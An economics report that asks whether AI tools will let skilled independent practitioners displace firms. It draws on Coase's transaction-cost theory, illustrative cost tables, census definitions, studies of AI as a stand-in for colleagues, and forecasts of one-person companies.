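# AI Tools and Independent Practice: Whether People Working Alone Can Displace Firms

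## What a firm does and what working alone means

A firm is an organisation that directs the work of a group of people and sells what they produce under its own name. Most engineers work in firms. Many plumbers and electricians are independent practitioners, meaning skilled people who have no employer, own their business and sell their work directly to customers. Both arrangements are old, and changes in technology and law have moved work back and forth between them.

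Some economists and technologists argue that cheap AI tools will move much skilled work towards independents, because a person with these tools can do without managers, colleagues and outside capital. This argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that more people will work alone, and the second is that people working alone will take over output that firms now produce. More people could work alone while firms still produced nearly everything they do today, so evidence for one claim does not by itself support the other.

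### Why firms exist

The usual starting point is *The Nature of the Firm*, in which Coase (1937) asked why organisations are needed if markets coordinate production so well. He had been taught that prices do all the coordinating. When a kind of labour earns more in one place than another, workers move there without anyone planning it. Inside a firm, however, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to.

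Coase considered several easy explanations for why firms exist and rejected them. Perhaps some people like taking orders and accept lower pay to do so, but it seemed more common to want to be one's own master. Perhaps a complicated division of labour needs something to coordinate it, but prices already do that. In the American economist Frank Knight's subtler account, confident people guarantee cautious people a wage and get the right to direct them in return. Coase replied that a contractor also gets a guaranteed sum for a finished job, with nobody directing the work, and that a person with unusually good judgment can sell advice instead of running a business. He accepted in a footnote that a private enterprise economy could therefore exist without firms, which leaves the question of what it would cost to run.

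Coase's own answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), added the costs of inspecting the work and settling disputes. Economists now call all of these transaction costs.

A firm avoids repeated negotiation by replacing many contracts with one. The employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the contract states only those limits. This arrangement is most useful when the firm cannot know in advance what work it will need. A company that needs a designer for two years cannot list the drawings it will want in month nineteen, but it can hire someone now and decide on the drawings later.

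The same reasoning explains why one giant firm does not produce everything. Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. The internal cost rises with size because managers get stretched and put resources to the wrong uses. It may also rise because people want more pay to work in a large organisation than in a small one.

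A new technology's effect on the size of firms then depends on which cost it cuts more. Coase's example was the telephone. In the main text he expected it to make firms larger because it made distant operations cheaper to run. In a footnote he allowed that firms would shrink if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising. AI tools plausibly cut both. They could help a householder find and check a lone electrician, and help a company with two hundred electricians schedule them. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so citing it as a prediction that firms will dissolve leaves out the savings in organising.

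### What a firm supplies to a skilled worker

A firm provides a worker, such as a structural engineer in a company of fifty people, with things that the worker would have to buy, borrow or do without if working alone.

An engineer at a firm who needs to know how wet clay will behave can ask a soil specialist down the corridor, without a quotation or a contract. An independent can buy the same advice. Coase observed that every business already pays many advisers, and that one could imagine a system in which people bought all advice as they needed it. But the independent must first realise that the question needs a specialist, then find one, agree a fee and judge the answer. A firm also has someone to decide which job comes first and who does which part, and to resolve conflicts such as drainage that runs through the foundations. An independent makes those decisions personally, usually in hours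 that no customer pays for.

The company also owns the instruments and software licences, and it pays salaries for months before the customer settles the bill. Markets can supply equipment and credit too. Coase noted that in the Lancashire cotton industry of the 1930s, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. Customers and reputation are harder to obtain this way. A developer who has never met the engineer will trust the company's name, whereas an independent starts with a personal record and whoever has heard of it.

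A firm also shares risk with its employees. They receive their salaries even in a month with no orders, and a claim over a cracked beam falls first on the business. Knight's guaranteed wage may not explain why firms exist, but employees do receive it, and independents have to replace it with insurance and savings. Finally, a firm trains juniors by paying them while they are still slow and putting them beside people who can correct them. The Economist, in a brief on Coase's theory, argues that short contracts hurt productivity because workers on them have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to one firm. This is an argument from incentives and does not establish how large the loss is.

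A tool that replaces one item in this bundle may do nothing for the others. For example, software that answers an engineer's questions about clay does not make the engineer known to customers.

### Minimum efficient scale

Some work is cheaper per unit when a producer does a lot of it. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a producer reaches the lowest cost per unit. Suppose a joinery workshop needs a cutting machine that costs $60,000 a year to own and run and can handle 600 jobs a year. Labour and materials add $400 to each job, and one joiner can complete 100 jobs a year.

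| Jobs a year | Joiners | Machines | Machine cost per job | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | $200 | $600 |
| 600 | 6 | 1 | $100 | $500 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 2 | $100 | $500 |

The minimum efficient scale here is 600 jobs, or six joiners. Growing to twelve does not lower the cost per job any further, and a joiner working alone has twice the cost per job of the six-person shop.

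Technology can help the lone joiner in two ways. If a manufacturer introduces a small machine that costs $10,000 a year and handles 100 jobs, the lone joiner's cost falls to $500 a job and the minimum efficient scale drops to one person. If instead the cost of the big machine falls to $6,000 a year, the lone joiner pays $460 a job and the six-person shop $410. The lone joiner's cost is then about 12% higher than the shop's, down from 100%, and a joiner with a good local reputation might survive that gap.

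Even without a new machine, the owner of a big one could rent out time on it at $100 a job. If arranging each rental costs the joiner another $30 in phone calls and waiting, the total is $530. So a large machine requires a large firm only where the transaction costs of sharing it are high. These figures illustrate the Lancashire weaver's situation.

### Forms of working alone

A solo practice is a business in which one practitioner does the skilled work, without partners or other practitioners on the payroll. A dentist who employs a receptionist still runs a solo practice, because nobody else does the dentistry. In a partnership, two or more practitioners own the business and share its profits. Work that partners do under common direction and sell in the partnership's name counts as firm-based production, just as employees' work does. An employer firm is any business with at least one paid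 employee.

The U.S. Census Bureau uses a different category. Its *Census Bureau Releases 2023 Nonemployer Statistics* (2025) defines nonemployer businesses as those that have no paid employees, are subject to federal income tax and have receipts of at least $1,000 a year (or $1 in construction). There are about 30 million of them, and the category overlaps only roughly with solo practice. It excludes a dentist with a receptionist but includes two architects in partnership with no staff, since partnerships and corporations count along with sole proprietors, according to the Bureau's *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology*. A company that leases its whole workforce from an outside payroll business reports no payroll of its own and can also be counted, and the Bureau has no reliable way to find such companies. The Bureau's *Nonemployer Definitions* also include businesses that are not the owner's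 main source of income.

Some cases, such as a consultant with one client, are hard to classify under any definition. Coase borrowed a test from the English law of master and servant, under which an employer may tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it, while an independent contractor manages the work and owes only the result. American wage law will soon apply a similar test. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule on November 19 that takes effect on January 22, 2027. It distinguishes workers who are in business for themselves from those who depend economically on the client. The two core factors are the degree of control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. Actual practice counts for more than the wording of the contract.

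By that test, a consultant who quotes a fixed price, chooses the method and loses money on a bad estimate is independent, even with only one client. A consultant who works in the client's office all week, takes instructions from the client's manager and bills by the hour counts here as part of firm-based production. Both may file the same kind of tax return and so look identical in the nonemployer figures. The new rule will not change that, because it does not affect tax classification.

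A driver who works through an app raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In June 2026 the International Labour Organisation, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work. According to Eurofound (2026), countries that ratify it must decide a worker's status from the facts of the daily work and not from the contract alone, but they can still find that a driver is self-employed. Whatever the law decides, this report does not count drivers as independent practitioners if the app finds the passenger, sets the fare and can close the account, because they are not selling directly to customers. It does count a plumber who gets enquiries through a website and quotes a price for each one. App driving is also weak evidence of displacement because, as The Economist mentions, taxi drivers in most cities were already self-employed before Uber arrived.

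A solo founder who plans to hire runs a solo practice until the first employee starts, and an employer firm after that. Plans to hire do not change the classification, but they affect how to interpret a count of such founders. If most of them hire within two years, a boom in solo businesses is the early stage of a boom in firms.

The plumber with one apprentice is the hardest case to classify. The plumber directs another person's work, which makes the business a small firm in Coase's sense, and pays the apprentice a wage, which makes it an employer business in the statistics. It is still a solo practice as defined here because the apprentice is not yet a practitioner. If the apprentice qualifies and stays on to take jobs alone, the business will no longer be a solo practice.

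### What counts as displacement

Displacement occurs when firms produce a smaller share of output because independent practitioners produce some of it instead. The solo share of a line of work is the value of what independents produce divided by the total value produced in that line. The number of businesses is not part of the calculation.

Suppose a city spends $100 million a year on electrical work. A hundred solo electricians each do $40,000 of that work, and firms do the rest. The table shows three hypothetical futures in which the number of solo electricians doubles.

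| | Solo businesses | Solo output | Firm output | Solo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | $4 million | $96 million | 4.0% |
| Small entrants | 200 | $5 million | $99 million | 4.8% |
| Displacement | 200 | $20 million | $80 million | 20.0% |
| New work | 200 | $20 million | $96 million | 17.2% |

In the small-entrant case, the hundred newcomers work evenings and weekends and produce $10,000 each. The number of solo electrical businesses doubles, but their share of output rises by less than one percentage point and the firms are busier than before. Such a gap between number and output is plausible. In notes to its older statistics, the U.S. Census Bureau described nonemployers as a large part of all businesses by number and a relatively small part by receipts.

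The last row can mislead in a different way, because the solo share more than quadruples while firms produce exactly what they did before. The independents have found jobs that nobody used to do, perhaps because each was too small to be worth quoting for. Coase made the general point in 1991 that an exchange does not happen when making it costs more than the gain from it. Cheaper transactions can therefore create work without taking any from firms. Showing displacement requires evidence that firms would otherwise have done the work, as well as a change in the share. Displacement can also happen without changing the number of businesses. A hundred solo electricians with better tools could each double their output by taking work from firms, and a count of businesses would be the same as before.

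The proper measure of the share is value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from others. The Census Bureau publishes receipts before expenses, which can overstate or understate the share. A solo builder who bills $100,000 and spends $80,000 of it on materials has added $20,000. If an independent electrician bills a building company $50,000 for work on a project, the company charges its customer $200,000, and neither buys anything else, the electrician accounts for a fifth of the receipts but a quarter of the value added. In the second case, the wiring may well have moved out of the firm, but the company still finds the customer and coordinates the site.

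## The argument that AI makes firms unnecessary for skilled work

An engineer who leaves a firm gives up its specialists, managers, equipment, credit and customers all at once, and sometimes its licence as well. A claim that AI makes the firm unnecessary therefore has to cover all of these. People who make the claim usually discuss only some of them, but the full argument needs five premises:

1. AI supplies the help that colleagues gave, such as a second opinion, a drawing or a draft report.
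2. AI removes the need for managers to plan, divide and check the work.
3. AI brings the equipment and money that the work requires within one person's reach.
4. Customers will buy from that person, at a price that leaves the gain with the practitioner.
5. The law lets the practitioner work alone.

The conclusion is that skilled people will do better outside firms, and that firms will lose work to them.

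All five premises have to hold for the same person and the same job. If AI can't replace colleagues, the engineer has to buy their help outside and pay the transaction costs Coase described, or turn down the jobs that need it. If AI can't replace managers, independents may win the jobs that one person can finish, but firms will keep those that need ten people working in the right order. If independents can't get the equipment or working capital themselves, somebody else has to provide it and will want a share of the income or a say in the business. If customers won't buy from a person they have never heard of, lower costs don't help. And if the law allows only a licensed company to sell the work, the practitioner still needs an employer.

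### An invented example

Suppose a firm bills customers $180 for an hour of an engineer's time and pays the engineer $70. The table shows where the other $110 goes, and what the same hour might cost an engineer who works alone with AI. All the figures are invented.

| Per billed hour | At the firm | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $180 | $180 |
| Support staff, or AI in their place | $30 | $5 |
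| Management | $20 | $0 |
| Unbilled time | $25 | $40 |
| Insurance and premises | $10 | $15 |
| Equipment | $5 | $10 |
| Firm's profit | $20 | $0 |
| Left for the engineer | $70 | $110 |

Unbilled time includes quotations, invoices and quiet weeks. At the engineer's wage of $70 an hour, it comes to about 21 minutes per billed hour at the firm and 34 minutes for the engineer working alone. The independent saves $65 on support, management and the firm's profit but spends $25 more on everything else, for a net gain of $40.

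The gain is sensitive to the assumptions. If the engineer still has to spend $30 on support, the gain falls to $15. If AI replaces the support staff but the engineer has to pay someone $20 for coordination, the gain falls to $20. If AI can do neither job, the engineer is left with $65, less than the firm pays. Equipment at $50 an hour instead of $10 would also eliminate the gain.

A fall in the price to $140 would have the same effect, because the independent would then keep $70, as the employee does. Some fall seems likely, because engineers have a reason to leave their firms as long as they can earn more than $70 alone, and each one who leaves adds to the competition for customers. Firms can also buy the same AI. A firm that cut its support costs from $30 to $5 could charge $155 without reducing wages or profit, and an independent who matched that price would earn only $15 more than the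 employee. If the firm also halved its management costs and accepted $5 less profit, it could charge $140.

Whether independents charging $140 displace firms depends on whether firms can match that price. If firms still need to charge $180, independents take their customers, although it is the customers who benefit and the engineers earn no more than before. If firms can also charge $140, customers have no reason to switch, and the only engineers who leave are those who would like to be their own boss for the same money. As with Coase's telephone, the outcome depends on whether costs fall more for firms or for independents.

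### More people able to do expert work

In the most careful version of the argument, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist Autor (2024) argued that AI could let more workers make the kind of high-stakes decisions now made by doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Autor called this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". The claim covers only part of the premise about colleagues, and Autor doesn't use it to predict anything about firms.

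The workers would still need a foundation of training. Autor imagines replacing the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house with the help of a YouTube video, though he has never touched electrician's pliers. The fuse box turns out to be different from the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire. The same video might have given a trained electrician exactly the help the job required. On this account, AI can widen the range of jobs that a qualified person takes on, which would help an independent electrician who has no colleague to ask.

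Autor's main precedent, the American nurse practitioner, predates AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to new training programmes, a certification system and a hard fight with the American Medical Association over what the law allowed nurses to do. So the premise about the law was false for these nurses until the law changed. The precedent also concerns which profession does the work, and a hospital can move work from its doctors to its nurses without shrinking.

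Autor's essay is in some tension with the premise about customers. He hopes that AI will lower the price of healthcare, education and legal advice by making expertise less scarce, and he points out that expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce. If AI lets many more people do the invented engineer's work, the rate moves from $180 towards $140 or below. Independents can keep the gain only if the tools become cheap while the skill stays rare.

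### Smaller firms or no firm

Another labour economist, Palagashvili (2026), told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in her testimony, *AI and the American Workforce*, that AI "may lower the minimum efficient scale of some forms of knowledge work", because it provides research, drafting, coding and design that used to require co-workers or a firm's facilities. She added that this "does not mean firms are disappearing". She expects some work to move, at the margin, from employment to contracting and solo production. Her figures show solo businesses growing faster in the fields most exposed to AI, but she told the senators that these figures don't establish AI as the cause.

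In a Hoover Institution interview (2026), Palagashvili illustrated the mechanism with a consultant who once relied on a junior colleague for slides, an editor for the text and an assistant for research. With AI doing much of this work, the consultant can leave the firm and work alone. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, asked why the same reasoning wouldn't lead to more businesses with a few employees. Palagashvili answered that this was equally plausible and that she hadn't tested it.

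This seems to me a serious gap for anyone who wants to get from her claim to the end of solo practice's disadvantages.

If the minimum efficient scale falls from ten people to four, a person working alone still has higher costs than a team of four. Davis did offer one reason AI might favour having no staff at all, since hiring even one employee brings paperwork and AI tools bring none. He also noted that remote work had made freelancers easier to use before ChatGPT arrived, so AI is not the only thing that has made outside help cheaper. Palagashvili said that freelancers she had interviewed complained of very high prices for health insurance. The invented example leaves out this cost, which would have to be subtracted from the $40.

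Others have stated her claim more strongly. According to the investment firm Marcellus, a Washington Post opinion piece cited her paper to support the prediction that "AI will drive more independence in the labor market". In her testimony, she used "may" rather than "will".

The economist Cowen (2023) suggested in *AI Could Be the End of Big Business as We Know It* that AI might help shift American employment from big companies to small ones. His example was Midjourney, an image-generating service with 11 full-time employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a similar company in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*. Two students started TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards, with less than $300, and it now earns about $1 million a month with 13 employees. One of the founders thinks it would have needed more than 100 employees a few years earlier. Both companies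 are evidence that a small firm can do what used to take a larger one, but they are still firms. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, expects the current wave of new businesses to create jobs as they grow, in which case many solo businesses would become employers.

Before ChatGPT existed, investors were already arguing that software could replace the firm. *As More Workers Go Solo, the Software Stack Is the New Firm* (Amble, Coolican and Rampell, 2021), from the venture capital company Andreessen Horowitz, lists what a firm gives a professional as operational support, customers and professional networks. It proposes a software platform for each profession that would bundle bookkeeping, payments, loans, insurance and new enquiries. This version of the argument is broader than most because it covers money and customers as well as help with the work. For example, banks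 often want a solo worker's personal assets as security for a business loan, and a platform with data on thousands of similar workers might negotiate better terms.

Amble and colleagues thought that finding customers was "often the most difficult part of going solo", though easier for a veteran who brings clients from an old job than for a newcomer. They also said the platforms would make money through subscriptions and a cut of payments or of the work they bring in. If a platform took 10% of the hypothetical engineer's $180, it would collect $18, so nearly half of the $40 gain from leaving an employer would go to another company.

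### Forecasts of one-person companies

Technology executives have made a much bolder prediction. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview that he and other chief executives had a betting pool on the year of the first "one-person billion-dollar company" (Confino, 2024, *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*). A unicorn is a privately owned start-up that investors value at $1 billion or more. In a longer version of the quotation, given by the writer Evan Armstrong, Altman first predicts ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations.

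The investors Confino interviewed expected the first such company to sell consumer software or goods online. A founder can build a software product once and then focus on finding users, whereas a carmaker needs separate buildings for procurement, manufacturing and sales. Business customers are harder to serve alone because they expect regular support and stronger security. One of the investors, James Currier, preferred the idea of a three-person company because, he said, people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, said he would put an asterisk next to any one-person company that relied on contractors for its design and coding.

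Very small companies with very high valuations also existed before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a few such companies could exist while nearly all engineers and electricians kept working where they do now. Skilled services also grow differently from software. An engineer who bills 1,500 hours a year at $180 an hour takes in $270,000. AI might help the engineer finish each job sooner, but every new job still needs the engineer's attention. The owner of a program can sell another copy without writing it again.

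The best-known candidate so far is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. According to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Matthew Gallagher started it from his house with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. Sales reached $401 million in 2025, and Gallagher then expected $1.8 billion for 2026. His brother was his only employee. Altman wrote in an email that he appeared to have won the bet.

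However, Medvi is a weak example of one person replacing a firm. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance. Gallagher also used two contract engineers and several media agencies, and he replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and his online legal service with a law firm. Medvi made $65 million in profit on $401 million in sales. Most of the rest went to the telehealth platforms, marketing and software, so Medvi's share of the value added was far smaller than its sales suggest. Gallagher ran the marketing and never practised medicine, so no independent practitioner took over the skilled work.

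The billion-dollar figure has problems too. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* pointed out that the $1.8 billion was a projection of annual sales and that nobody had valued the company. It also listed a warning letter from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, a class action over spam emails, and advertisements with doctors who do not appear to exist. Gallagher said the letter concerned an affiliate. If deceptive advertising brought in many of the customers, we can learn little from Medvi's sales about whether customers will trust an honest person working alone.

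Ben Broca comes closer to working alone. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) reported that the company he founded in California in December 2025, which sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, had 10,000 paying customers and no employees. Broca expected up to $10 million in revenue in 2026. That is a lot for one person, but investors would have to value the company at a hundred times its revenue to make it a unicorn. Maor Shlomo reached a different limit with Base44, a service that builds software from written descriptions. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million a few months after launch, partly because he lacked the consumer marketing expertise that Wix had built over years.

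Some forecasters go further and predict companies with no people in them. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reported that Altman and his friends now have a betting pool on the first billion-dollar company run entirely by AI agents, though Altman said the technology wasn't ready. In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, the investor Andy Tang talked of agents creating "founderless unicorn companies". These predictions undercut the case for independent practice. If AI could do everything in an engineering business, including the engineering, customers would need neither the firm nor the independent engineer.

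In a Fast Company column of February 2026, Andy Kurtzig predicted that within five years professionals "from lawyers to plumbers" would operate at "a scale previously possible only for mid-sized or even larger companies". He cited a 22.5% fall since 2020 in the number of American businesses with 250 to 499 employees, and the $1.75 trillion produced by 30.4 million solo businesses. The fall doesn't show who took over the work, and the output averages about $58,000 per business, far below the scale of a mid-sized company. AI may answer a plumber's phone, order parts and send invoices, but the plumber can still repair only one boiler at a time, and would have to hire other plumbers to operate at the scale of a company with 250 employees.

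## Whether AI can stand in for colleagues

Colleagues at a firm help an engineer in three ways. They share the work, as when a junior produces the drawings. They supply knowledge the engineer lacks, as when a soil specialist explains how the clay will behave. They also catch mistakes, as when a senior engineer reads the calculations and notices a load entered twice. AI could be good at one of these and poor at another, so evidence about one shouldn't count as evidence about all three.

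Two of the best-known experiments used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that mostly answered questions in a chat. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, with little supervision, and they can work in teams of dozens. The older results therefore probably understate how much labour and knowledge AI can supply now, but it is less clear that they understate its value as a check on a person's work.

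### Knowledge the practitioner lacks

The closest thing to a direct test took place at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, analysed the work of 791 employees whom they had randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, everyone worked on a real product problem from their own business unit. Experts scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

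| Group | Solutions | Average quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Share among the best 10% of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the unaided solo group to about its 64th percentile. The researchers concluded that one person with AI matched a pair without it. For people who already had AI, a human partner added almost nothing to average quality. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, so a partner may still have helped produce outstanding solutions. That difference, however, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

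Much of the gain seems to come from AI supplying knowledge that employees lacked. Without AI, research staff proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed ideas about the market, but this difference disappeared with AI. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, AI raised quality by 0.32 standard deviations, while having a partner made no detectable difference.

This is good evidence that AI can stand in for colleagues, but the people working alone were not independent practitioners. They worked alone for one day, inside a company where they had spent about twelve years on average. They used its data, and a trainer had just refreshed their memory of its methods. The AI users also wrote much longer answers, roughly 890 words against 380, which may have impressed the evaluators. The scores are also for proposals, and a mistake in a proposal does little harm.

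Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser that they could consult through WhatsApp. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the adviser had no effect overall, but owners whose businesses were already doing well increased their revenue by 15%, while those who were doing badly lost 8%.

The same review describes a field experiment with software developers in which the less experienced gained the most. The contrast may arise because developers at a company work on tasks someone else has chosen and colleagues usually review their code, while the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which advice to follow, with their own money. This is a guess, but it fits Autor's fuse box story, in which the same video helps a trained electrician and endangers an amateur.

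If that is right, AI can fill gaps in a good practitioner's knowledge but can't make a poor practitioner good. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) are more optimistic in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, a review of 112 studies. They take the Procter & Gamble result to mean that AI may be especially useful to "solo or novice founders", who often lack expertise outside their own field. The Kenyan result supports this for solo founders who are already competent, but gives some reason to doubt it for novices.

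AI advice is also limited because competitors can consult the same tools. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 291,314 product launches in which the share of distinctive ideas fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT appeared. This matters less to an electrician, whose customers want safe wiring, than to someone who sells original designs.

### Extra hands

Startups offer some evidence on whether a business wants fewer people when AI does more of its work. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups in an online programme for founders that began in September 2025. Every startup got technical training and access to frontier models. Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, puts the value of the credits and tools at about $25,000 per startup. The researchers randomly assigned 255 startups to study how other companies had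 reorganised their work around AI, and the other 260 to attend workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because both groups had AI, the experiment measures the effect of knowing where to use it.

Over about ten weeks, the first group found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, completed 12% more tasks and was 18% more likely to win paying customers. Its revenue was 1.9 times as high, with the largest gains among the most successful startups, but its demand for labour was the same. These founders could apparently grow faster without hiring more people, so they needed less labour per dollar of revenue, but they didn't plan to do without colleagues. Buteau adds that the extra tasks were internal ones, such as building the product and modelling the finances. The founders didn't talk to customers or pitch to investors any more than the control group did.

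The effect on capital was larger. Founders in the first group wanted 39.5% less outside investment, or about $220,000 less according to Buteau, which implies a fall from roughly $560,000 to $340,000. But the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), defines capital demand as the investment that founders expect to need, so the figure doesn't show how much investment they could do without. Investors' behavior has changed less. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* reports that first funding rounds shrank by about 12% among venture capital firms that concentrate on the industries most affected by generative AI.

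*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup in the experiment, a field services company that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules. A solo electrician often does these jobs in the evening for no pay, so the same modules could free several hours a week, though a firm with two hundred electricians can use them too. AI agents also can't help hold a steel beam, so an independent who needs a second person on site still has to find one.

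Startups that rely heavily on AI still typically seem to have teams, though smaller ones. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied nearly 2,900 startups that had gone through the accelerator Y Combinator, along with tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives their main result as about 25% fewer workers than comparable companies, at similar or higher valuations. That is about six people where a comparable company has eight. Kim and Koning also found that a primary way these startups avoid hiring large teams is to build AI into the product they sell, not just give AI tools to their staff, but an engineer who sells hours of professional judgment has no such product.

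### A check on mistakes

One result in the Procter & Gamble experiment favours human colleagues. Participants wrote down five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, against roughly 37% for people who had AI, whether alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would give 20%. The AI users still produced better solutions because all of their ideas were better.

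Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree with its user, whereas a human teammate objects. People may also understand an idea less well when AI has developed much of it. But the researchers point out that participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so the result is about how people used GPT-4 in a workshop. It doesn't establish how well a current model would criticise five ideas if asked.

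For people working alone, the more serious problem is an error that nobody notices. Lu and colleagues warn that a false claim from an AI model, such as an invented fact about a market, can enter a founder's first idea and affect later decisions. Lawyers have filed court documents citing precedents that AI made up. A colleague in a firm might catch such an error before it reached the client, but someone working alone may have no second reader and is also the person the client will sue. The experiments provide little evidence of how often such errors go unnoticed. The startup trial's registration lists revenue, customers and survival among its outcomes, but no count of errors.

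In some fields a machine can do the checking, so one person can now direct a very large amount of work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on a proof for about seven years, mostly alone, and announced it in 1993. A referee then found a gap, which Wiles took another year to close with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

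The AI company Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It had published the proof that September. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker would reject any faulty step the agents wrote, so the researcher didn't have to find their mistakes. People still had to verify that the formal statement matched the theorem, which is easy when the statement fits on one line.

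The agents supplied the labor and much of the knowledge, and the proof checker replaced the referee. So on a very hard task of this kind, AI can replace all three things that colleagues provide. But two features of the case limit how far it applies to independent practice. First, most skilled work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Software can check an engineer's arithmetic and compare a beam with the building code, but it can't tell whether the clay under the site matches the survey or whether the client described the building correctly. Second, the researcher worked at the large company that had built the agents, so although one person directed the work of a team, the output still came from a firm.

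### When every task has to succeed

An independent therefore gets good help from AI on some tasks and little on others. Whether that is enough depends on how the tasks fit together. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which a job consists of several essential tasks, and doing one badly spoils the whole job. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

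Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this theory to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains that a worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each, and h/(n − k) hours on each remaining task once a machine does k of them.

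Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and has four tasks: site visits, calculations, drawings and dealing with clients. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and ten hours gives a quality of 1.

| What AI does | Quality of AI's work | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drawings | 1.0 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
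| Drawings | 0.5 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Drawings | 0.4 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Drawings and calculations | 0.5 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If AI draws as well as the engineer did, output more than doubles. Even if AI draws only half as well, output rises by 19%, because the engineer does everything else better. The remaining tasks also become more valuable. A 10% improvement in dealing with clients used to add 0.10 to output, but it adds 0.24 when AI draws as well as the engineer did. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that a worker's income can rise when a machine takes over part of the job.

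The numbers overstate the benefit of automation, since few engineers would double the quality of their client meetings by making them twice as long. If the extra hours added nothing, drawings at half quality would cut output to 0.5. The engineer would then do better to draw by hand or to spend the spare hours on another customer.

Gans and Goldfarb write about workers in general, but the focus mechanism should matter most to independents, because they have the most tasks to hand off. An engineer at a firm already has someone else to send the invoices and answer the phone. This division of labour leaves the engineer with fewer tasks, and AI offers independents some of the same benefit.

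A single weak step can also limit how often an independent completes a whole job without an error. Suppose a job has six steps and each goes right 95% of the time. All six then go right in 74% of jobs, or 86% if a colleague catches half the errors in every step. An independent who is equally reliable at five of the steps but gets the sixth right only 70% of the time completes 54% of jobs without an error. Even perfect AI help with the other five steps could raise that only to 70%. A firm can give the sixth step to somebody who is good at it. An independent without such help depends on how good AI is at their weakest task, so AI's average ability across the job can be misleading.

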